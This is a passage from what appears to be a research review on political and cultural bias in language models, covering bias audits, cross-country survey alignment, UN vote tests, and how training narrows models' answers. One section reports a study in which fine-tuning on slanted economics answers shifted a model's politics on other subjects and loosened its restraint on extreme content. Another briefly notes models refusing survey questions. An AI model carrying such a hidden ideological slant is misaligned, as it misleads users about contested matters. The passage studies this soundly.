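| GPT-5-mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

DeepSeek-V2 was almost exactly in the centre by default but would argue for very few other positions. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a clear left-libertarian default but would argue for the widest range of positions. An audit that recorded only defaults would make DeepSeek look more balanced, although a user who wanted to hear several sides would get more from Gemini. Most models did not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

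A model can have a small window even if its developer has not forbidden any views, because it may be bad at playing roles or may hedge so much that the rater marks its essays as neutral. The measure also does not account for quality, so a weak essay for lower taxes counts as much as a strong one.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both have tests for political bias, and each compares answers to users with different politics. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), about 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each with five versions that range from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 looks for five faults in the answers:

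- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side better than the other
- refusing without good reason

It then gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Angry liberal prompts produced more bias than angry conservative ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that conservatives moved answers more, because the two studies tested different things. OpenAI varied the opinion and tone of the question and scored the quality of the answer, while Törnberg and Schimmel varied the user's identity and measured how far the answer moved.

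OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean that one political response in a hundred was biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as a request for an essay supporting the Democrats' health care policy and a request for one supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the model helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The conditions were not quite equal, because the Claude models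 ran with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

Newer Claude models have similar scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as similar to its earlier models on bias. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish between good models on this test.

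Even-handedness in this sense is closest to steerable pluralism, because it measures whether a model will help each side when asked. A model could score very well even if it flattered liberals and conservatives equally, or always leaned left when nobody asked for a particular side. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent around the time that American readers rated Grok's default answers the most left-leaning. The test also uses single requests, so it would not detect the change that Timoneda found when Claude had already learned a user's views.

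Hall objects that the companies use their own models as judges, and reports that these judgements often differ from how Americans see the same answers. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, another AI developer, on unrelated matters, but the objection is reasonable. Anthropic did check its results with another company's model, GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human raters in a similar test agreed 85 per cent of the time. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that did not do what the user had asked.

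Outsiders can check Anthropic's test more easily than OpenAI's. Anthropic published its requests and the judge's instructions, so anyone can repeat the test with different models or human judges. OpenAI published sample prompts and a simplified version of its instructions, which would help someone build a similar test but not repeat the original. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimate from real ChatGPT conversations.

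### What a sound audit would report

A sound audit would give the default answer in free text as well as on a fixed scale, and report how much it changes between wordings and repeated runs. It would then vary the user. Timoneda proposes reporting four results for each topic:

- how often the system takes a position
- whether that depends on the user's politics
- how far the position moves towards the user
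- what the system conveys when it refuses

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should test profiles and stated opinions separately. Including a settled question and a trivial one, as Timoneda did, would show whether a system adapts to every user on every subject or only on certain subjects.

Readers from different parties should judge at least a sample of the answers, and the researchers should publish the prompts, the scoring rules and the full conversations. They should also repeat the audit for each new version of a model. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because the earlier conversations had been saved, and Grok 3 is no longer available to test.

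Audits would be more useful for expert disputes if they scored claims about causes separately from recommendations. If a model tells a union member that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs and tells a restaurant owner that it eliminates many, it has misled at least one of them about the evidence. If it gives both the same account but helps each argue for a different policy, it has adapted to their values without changing the facts. A single left–right score would not distinguish between these two cases.

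## Do models favour the outlook of particular countries and cultures?

A model's answers may fall between those of American Democrats and Republicans but still be far from what most people in Egypt or South Korea think. To measure such differences, researchers give models questions from international surveys and compare their answers with those of people in each country.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Many later studies build on *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,203 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question asks whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce.

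As in OpinionQA, the researchers compare the probability that a model gives each option with the share of people who chose it. Their similarity score for a country is the average over all questions of 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

M = (P + Q) / 2

distance = √[½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)]

P is the people's distribution, Q is the model's, and M is the midpoint between them. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no options. The similarity score is 1 minus this distance. If people split evenly between two options, a model that splits 60/40 scores about 0.91, and a model that always picks the same option scores about 0.44. Unlike OpinionQA's measure, this one ignores the order of the options.

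Durmus and colleagues tested only one model, an early Anthropic system that had learned mostly from English text and from ratings by North Americans. They asked the questions in three ways:

- **Default.** With the original wording, the answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
- **Naming a country.** When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers moved towards that country's.
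- **Translating the question.** Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect. Answers in Russian still matched Americans and Canadians better than Russians.

Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond and asking it in that country's language could give opposite results. In the survey, 57 per cent of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model chose that answer when asked how someone from Turkey would respond, but chose free speech when asked the same question in Turkish.

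Even the countries whose answers were closest to the model's sometimes differed from it widely. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. Researchers still use the dataset. *Wrong Together* (2026), for example, tests simulated respondents from 12 countries on 60 of its questions.

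### Does the match with Western countries persist?

Current models still lean towards certain countries, but not all of those countries are Western. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models with ten indicators from the World Values Survey and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to compare cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, equality and participation.

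The models estimated what percentage of people would choose each option, first for "a population of adults" and then for each of 40 named countries. The second column below lists the countries for which a model's estimates were closest to those it gave when no country was named.

| Model | Countries closest to the default | Average distance from the survey, no country named | Average distance from the survey, country named |
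|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Uruguay, United States, Argentina | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Argentina, Uruguay, Taiwan | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Argentina, Uruguay, United States | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Taiwan, Singapore, United States | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model whose default was at the centre would have been closer to the 40 countries, on average, than any of these four models were. When given no country, the models described a population much like that of Uruguay, Taiwan or the United States.

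In other tests, the United States ranks nearer the top of the countries that models resemble. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a questionnaire based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures. By default, most were closest to the United States. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

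The lean also affects factual answers. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on the country, without naming one. Half of the models' answers were right for the United States, although American answers made up only 26 per cent of the data. The excess over that share ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, developed in Abu Dhabi, to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

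There is little evidence on whether the lean has shrunk since 2023, because these studies use different questions and scores. The closest to a repeat is *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), which gave 12 models the same ten survey questions that a 2024 study gave five GPT models. The average position was close to the earlier one, but most of the 12 models were old or small. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaned much less towards self-expression, scoring 1.3 on that axis compared with the earlier GPT average of 3.4.

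### Naming a country

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways users can mention a country. Four models answered 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. The table shows how much closer each model's answers came to the survey than its answers to the plain English question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

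| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the survey language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says they are from the country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Model predicts how someone from the country would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

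Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but it reduced the gap by only about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer, which cannot match the range of answers people gave in each country.

A common objection is that naming a country in the prompt produces a stereotype. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, about 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent and "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent, although 42 per cent of Russians had chosen "morally acceptable".

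Newer models seem to do better, at least when they estimate percentages. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, naming the country reduced the average gap between the models' estimates and the survey results by 61 to 71 per cent. Crude stereotypes would tend to exaggerate the differences between countries, but no model's estimates showed significantly larger differences than the survey did.

Models still do poorly on some countries and subjects. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. Wedgwood and colleagues found that models adjusted well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated institutional trust in India and underestimated it in China, where it is high.

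The models' estimates of a country's values can also be out of date. On average, they most resembled a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured only 45 to 68 per cent of the change. Adding the survey year to the prompt made almost no difference to how well the estimates matched the latest results.

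### Does the developer's country matter?

China is the best test case because its companies build many leading models and its government requires those models to reflect socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. The comparison used a questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

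All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the average difference in similarity was about 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Matching the prompt's language to a nationality raised similarity to that nationality by only about 0.04, as did matching the model's persona. A few questions accounted for much of the difference. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

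Not every Chinese model fits this pattern. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen's answers in Chinese closely matched Hofstede's account of Chinese culture. DeepSeek's answers were about as unfavourable to hierarchy as those of American models. American models also differ from one another, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came acceptably close to Chinese survey answers when prompted in Chinese or given a Chinese persona, but GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models stayed close to American ones.

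Wedgwood and colleagues also tested smaller models built for speakers of Arabic, Russian and Hindi. When asked to predict local answers, none improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and the Arabic model, Jais, got slightly worse. This does not show that local models represent their users less well, because the score measures improvement over a model's own answers in English. A local model whose English answers already matched those of people in Egypt would have little room to improve.

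### Changing the language

In most of these tests, translating a question into another language did little to bring the answers closer to those of its speakers, but translation can still change the answers in other ways. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the language changed which position counted as neutral. The direction of the shift depended on the topic, so no language had a fixed lean. The researchers also grouped languages that produced similar results and compared the groups with well-known cultural blocs. The typical agreement was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

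In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) tested whether language also changes how models behave in a diplomatic crisis. Six models played the parties to a fictional maritime dispute based on the one between Greece and Turkey. They played ten five-round games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o rated how coercive each public statement was, from 0 to 1.

Llama 4, which played the country based on Greece, became more coercive in Turkish, and its average rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the American role, fell from 0.48 to 0.19, and DeepSeek-R1, which played an international institution, fell from 0.87 to 0.76. GPT-4o, in the Turkish role, barely changed. Mehmetcik reports that the first three changes remain significant after correcting for twelve tests. The published p-values support this only for Llama 4, although DeepSeek-R1's p-value looks too high for an effect of that size.

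Even a real change might not come from the language alone. Each model played only one role, and Turkish text probably describes Greece differently than English text does. The Turkish briefing also used terms close to those of Turkey's maritime doctrine, which could have made the real dispute more prominent. And because the models replied to one another, one model's milder tone could have softened another's.

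Mehmetcik compares GPT-4o's result with an earlier finding that GPT-5.5 became more coercive in Turkish, and suggests that OpenAI improved its multilingual training between the two. But GPT-4o is the older model, so any change went the other way. With ten games per language, the study gives some evidence that language can change a model's behaviour, but not enough to predict the direction of the change for a new model or dispute.

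### Votes at the United Nations

Survey answers come from individuals, but countries also take public positions through their governments. In Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, four models voted on 5,602 General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2012. The prompt told each model to act as a delegate but did not name a country. The researchers then compared its votes with those of 200 delegations, using Cohen's kappa:

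κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a delegation each vote yes 80 per cent of the time and no the rest of the time, they will agree on 68 per cent of votes by chance. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, kappa is 0.22.

All four models agreed most with delegations from Latin America and from West and Central Africa, though not strongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to real delegations, but even its highest scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.35. The United States ranked 181st out of 200 for Gemini, while the other three models agreed with it slightly and tended to vote against China and North Korea.

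This is consistent with the survey results, because a government's votes can differ from its citizens' values. American governments have often opposed resolutions that most members supported, so a model that approves of most resolutions will vote more like countries that usually vote yes. Kappa removes the agreement expected by chance, but two voters can still reach a higher score if they vote yes about equally often. The pattern may reflect a tendency to approve of resolutions rather than sympathy with any region.

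### Judging the great powers

Military scenarios show that models can advise countries differently, but they don't measure how favourably models judge those countries. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tests this with 722 records from the UN Security Council. It runs five tests of how four models see the Council's permanent members and defines an unbiased result for each test. Overall, the models were biased against China and Russia and in favour of Britain, France and the United States. The pattern also broadly held for Qwen3-30B, the only Chinese model tested.

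The strength of this evidence depends on the baselines. In one test, the models chose the less cooperative or less responsible of two countries. The researchers built the baseline from votes on failed draft resolutions, giving half a point for a vote in favour, nothing for an abstention and minus one for a vote against. They then adjusted the scores for who had proposed each draft. China, which voted against few drafts, ranked first on peace and security. All four models judged China more harshly than the baseline did on six of the Council's eight functions, and Britain more kindly on six or seven. But this baseline treats support for a draft as cooperation whatever the draft said, so someone who thinks a vetoed draft was one-sided would reject the baseline.

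Actual votes give a firmer baseline. The models predicted how each country had voted on 66 failed drafts, and a positive total meant that a model predicted more support than the country had given. Totals for the three Western powers ranged from +13 to +25. GPT-4o-mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, but the other three models scored +4 to +9 for China and close to zero for Russia. In this test, most of the models favoured the Western powers but were not hostile to China.

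In another test, Choi and colleagues told models that a veto had blocked a resolution that had actually passed, and asked who had cast it. Mistral's model named Russia about 89 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini named the United States about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers count every such answer as bias, because nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But the models had to name someone, and Russia and the United States have cast most of the Council's vetoes, so both were sensible guesses.

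The other two tests fit the overall pattern better. When models ranked the five countries by their contributions in various subjects, they placed China below its baseline and the United States above its own in almost every category. In headlines meant to be neutral, all four models were slightly less favourable to Russia and more favourable to France.

### What a national average hides

A single score for a country leaves out disagreement among its people. On Haslett and colleagues' moral values questionnaire, the average Chinese response was slightly more similar to the responses of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model could therefore look American on this test even if it gave the average Chinese answer. But every model leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did, and the problem did not arise on the World Values Survey questions, so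 averaging explains only part of the result.

GlobalOpinionQA compares whole distributions of answers, which preserves more of the disagreement than comparing averages. However, a model that matches a country overall can still be wrong about groups within it. Many datasets omit minority answers, and Mehmetcik cites a review that found 97.1 per cent of datasets for cultural alignment focus on the majority view.

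### Do the scores survive rewording?

Nguyen and Ahmad object that a model's place on a cultural map can depend on how the question is asked. They tried 30 versions of the prompt, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and repeated one version ten times. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the model's own answers varied more than answers typically differed between models.

A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the researchers' version of the map. When asked whether homosexuality can be justified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first on 25 of 29 reworded prompts. The researchers could not place two other models on the map because Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride.

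Daryani and colleagues asked models for percentages instead of single answers, and they say this method appears relatively insensitive to wording. They cite *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2026), in which Liu, Kaneko and Chu found correlations above 0.96 between the percentages models gave under different wordings. But those percentages are the models' estimates of what people think, not the answers models give users.

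The noise measure also makes a shared lean look less certain than it is. Nguyen and Ahmad divide the noise by the differences between models, so if all models gave similar Western answers, even a little noise would produce a high ratio. With neutral wording, all ten models they could place, including four Chinese ones, were on the self-expression side of the map. This result is better evidence of a shared lean than of any ranking between the models, but it may not hold in other languages because every prompt was in English.

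## Why do models' answers converge on a narrow set of views?

Models from different companies, and even different countries, often lean the same way, and two models agree about economics more often than two economists do. The cause could be the text a model first learns from, the example answers it imitates or the ratings that shape it afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these explanations by changing a model's training and measuring the effect. For others, they have only found a correlation between a lean in the data and a lean in the answers, which a third factor could explain.

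### What the training text contains

Models first learn from text collected mostly from the web, and some countries supply far more of it than others. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American sources made up less than 0.2 per cent of text, speech and video datasets on average. It also describes a test in which models recalled events in the United States much better than events in France or Brazil. In *AtlasNLP* (2026), the United States, China, India, Britain and Germany account for 36 per cent of the country labels on research datasets about language, and 39 countries have none. Researchers mostly build such datasets for particular tasks, so the datasets are only a rough guide to the text used to train a commercial model.

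Training data also represents political positions unevenly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning (per cent) | Right-leaning (per cent) | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
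|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, first training text | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Falcon 2, first training text | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3, first training text | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The labels are imperfect. On a set of news articles, the labelling models correctly identified 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. But they also labelled 14 per cent of neutral articles as political. Since about 95 per cent of the training documents are neutral, even a much lower error rate would leave many of them mislabelled as political.

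Ceron and colleagues then had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated at 0.88 with those in the training documents. Most base models already showed the pattern, so human ratings cannot be its only source. But eight issues is a small sample, and the positions in the three collections of training text were very similar. Showing that the text causes the lean would require models trained on text with clearly different politics.

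*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* comes closer to that test. Its researchers gave an open model extra training on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. This is experimental evidence that training text can change political answers. The research also found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, but this part, which UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes as covering 37 countries, is only correlational. In Good Authority's *State Media Control Impacts the Output of US Based LLMs*, the researchers acknowledge that none of their studies alone proves that state media control influences models. State media does reach the training data, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026)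 extracted 118 million state media articles from public collections built for training language models.

Nobody appears to have counted how much training text comes from economists, sociologists, psychologists or military analysts, so the idea that models sound like economists because they were trained on more economics is a guess.

### Learning from example answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often then train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and after that with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much the answers narrowed at each stage in OLMo 3, using the copies of the model that its developer published after each stage. They had each copy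 answer every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to contested topics, and used embeddings to measure how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning.

| Stage | Change for the "Think" model (per cent of the base model's diversity) | Change for the "Instruct" model |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
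| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Think was trained on answers from only two other models, while Instruct's training examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues believe this explains why Think's answers narrowed so sharply at the first stage. But Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some of the lost diversity, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Each version was trained directly from an earlier one, so the changes are effects of the training, but it is uncertain which part of the training mattered.

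Other copies went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept an average of 93 per cent of the base model's diversity but were much less accurate at mathematics. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78 per cent of its diversity.

Training a model to imitate people does not have to narrow its range of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. They measured the chance that two answers to the same question match. In a population split 60/40, two people chosen at random give the same answer 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a model always gives the majority answer, its answers match every time, or 1.9 times as often.

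Before the extra training, three of the four models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough survey answers, all four came close to the human rate. This experiment suggests that the variety of the examples matters more than imitation itself.

### Rewarding the answers that people prefer

Training on ratings can turn a modest majority into a single answer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters approve only of answer A, which says young men join armed groups for lack of work, and 40 per cent approve only of answer B, which blames political exclusion. If a model gives answer A in a share q of its runs, then

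average approval = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer answer B. A model that gave the two answers in those proportions would get an average approval of 52 per cent, while a model that always gave A would get 60 per cent. Training that maximises average approval therefore produces a model that always gives A, and 40 per cent of the raters never see the answer they prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a 51/49 split leads to the same result.

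In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The best possible model then follows this rule:

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(reward / β)

P₀ is the probability that the starting model gave the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. The reward is a score fitted to raters' choices. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 60/40, the standard method gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, because exp(0.41) is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40. The odds of A over B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/β.

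| Starting split between A and B | β | Final share of answer A (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 60 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 80/20 | 1 | 86 |
| 20/80 | 1 | 27 |
| 20/80 | 0.1 | 94 |

The model's answers split in the same proportions as the raters' if the starting model is evenly split and the penalty weight β is 1. A weak penalty lets the majority answer dominate, while a strong one preserves much of the starting model's lean. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards one answer to maximising the average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

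Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on two small, older models. For many pairs of answers, the starting model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, possibly because longer answers are less probable. Replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in the other, so the training objective caused part of the concentration. OpinionQA found a similar concentration in OpenAI's post-trained models, but comparing finished models cannot show which training step produced it.

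The raters also push models toward similar answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer answers that were already highly probable under the base model, even when a less typical answer is equally correct. They also cite a proof that pooling ratings from people with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting method in which the option with the best average rank wins.

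A Borda count can favour compromise answers. Suppose 45 per cent of raters rank an answer about jobs first, a blend second and an answer about exclusion last, while another 45 per cent have the reverse order. The other 10 per cent rank the blend first. The blend then beats each of the others head to head by 55 to 45, even though only 10 per cent of raters prefer it to both.

Reward models, which predict human ratings during training, may also handle disagreement badly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely when the raters disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. The second result is weak evidence of a flaw, because correlations tend to fall whenever the answers being compared are similar in quality.

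### Do views disappear, or do they move into one answer?

If raters prefer answers that combine several views, a model may give nearly the same answer every time, but with more views in each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) makes this argument and compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model gave both sides much more often, in answers about eleven times as long, and its answers varied less between runs.

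On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, the researchers looked for content that the base model produced and the chat model left out. Most of it came from answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful. They concluded that post-training mainly removes poor answers and combines the useful information into one reply. But GPT-4 judged whole answers, so it could have rated an unusual view as unhelpful because the base model expressed it badly.

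Later work supports only part of this conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the diversity lost by removing wrong answers from the diversity lost among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the loss on one set of programming problems, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. They conclude that both effects reduce diversity, in proportions that depend on the task.

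Contested questions have no answer key, so nobody can divide the loss in the same way. Single answers seem to leave out most of people's viewpoints. In tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, eight models covered only about 35 to 42 per cent of them.

Models still seem able to produce many of the missing views. Kirsten and colleagues got more valid answers by asking repeatedly, and Yao (2026) found in *More Is Not More* that giving models an occupation widened their range of opinions, while more random sampling barely did. For these views, post-training has changed models' default answers more than the range of answers they can produce.

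### One character for every subject

Post-training also teaches a model to write as a particular character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared this character with others that a model can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. They averaged these numbers for each role to give it a position relative to the others.

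The main direction on this map ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. The roles most like it included generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. In two of the models, the roles least like it included zealot and fool. The traits closest to it included "moderate" in Gemma and "diplomatic" in Llama.

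A model tends to answer questions on every subject as the same character, so that character can affect all its answers. A diplomatic synthesizer would tend to weigh the various causes of crime, war and poverty in a measured tone, whereas a zealot would pick one cause and argue for it. This may help explain why models almost never "strongly agree" with a proposition that many economists strongly support.

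The experiments support only part of that explanation. When Lu and colleagues altered a model's activations to push it away from the assistant character, it became more likely to take on another identity fully. The character therefore affects how models play roles, but the researchers did not measure opinions on contested questions. Post-training may also have built the character partly from what the base model had already learned. Gemma's base model, the only one they could compare, had nearly the same map, so the differences between roles probably came from the original training text.

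A small amount of further training can change who a model seems to be speaking as, and with that its answers on subjects the training never mentioned. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* demonstrated this in July 2026. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers used dry academic prose, stayed on economics, and named no parties or politicians. The right-leaning set, for example, favoured free markets and fiscal restraint. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

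A judge scored the copies' answers on other subjects from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average, right-leaning economics moved the answers 0.19 to the right, and left-leaning economics moved them 0.17 to the left. The shift extended to criminal justice, the environment, cultural taste, and even everyday matters such as holidays and food. Answers to questions with no political association, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

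Showing the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in a prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics. For the right-leaning set, it reproduced little of the shift on other topics. The copy trained on balanced economics also ended up to the right of the original. Economics may carry some right-leaning associations even when the arguments are balanced, or the original model may have started to the left of what the researchers considered balanced.

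The training also seems to have weakened the model's restraint on extreme content, apart from any change in its politics. The right-trained copy's score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views, and slightly more, from 0.11 to 0.31, on questions that invited hard-left views.

Because the copies differed only in their training answers, this is good experimental evidence that a slant on one subject can spread to others. The size of the effect varies a good deal with the model and the training data. In Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. In GPT-4.1, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the left-leaning shift, but it remained significant in all ten political and cultural categories, while the right-leaning shift remained significant in only two.

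Commercial post-training uses far more varied data, so the study does not show that this process produces the usual left lean. It does give developers a reason to be careful with disciplinary material, because training a model on economists' answers could also change what it says about crime or the environment. From reading the outputs, the researchers think the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and carries that identity to other subjects, but they have not tested this.

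### Why different models resemble one another

None of this means that two companies' models must give the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known study of whether they do. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with identical texts scoring 1.

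When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

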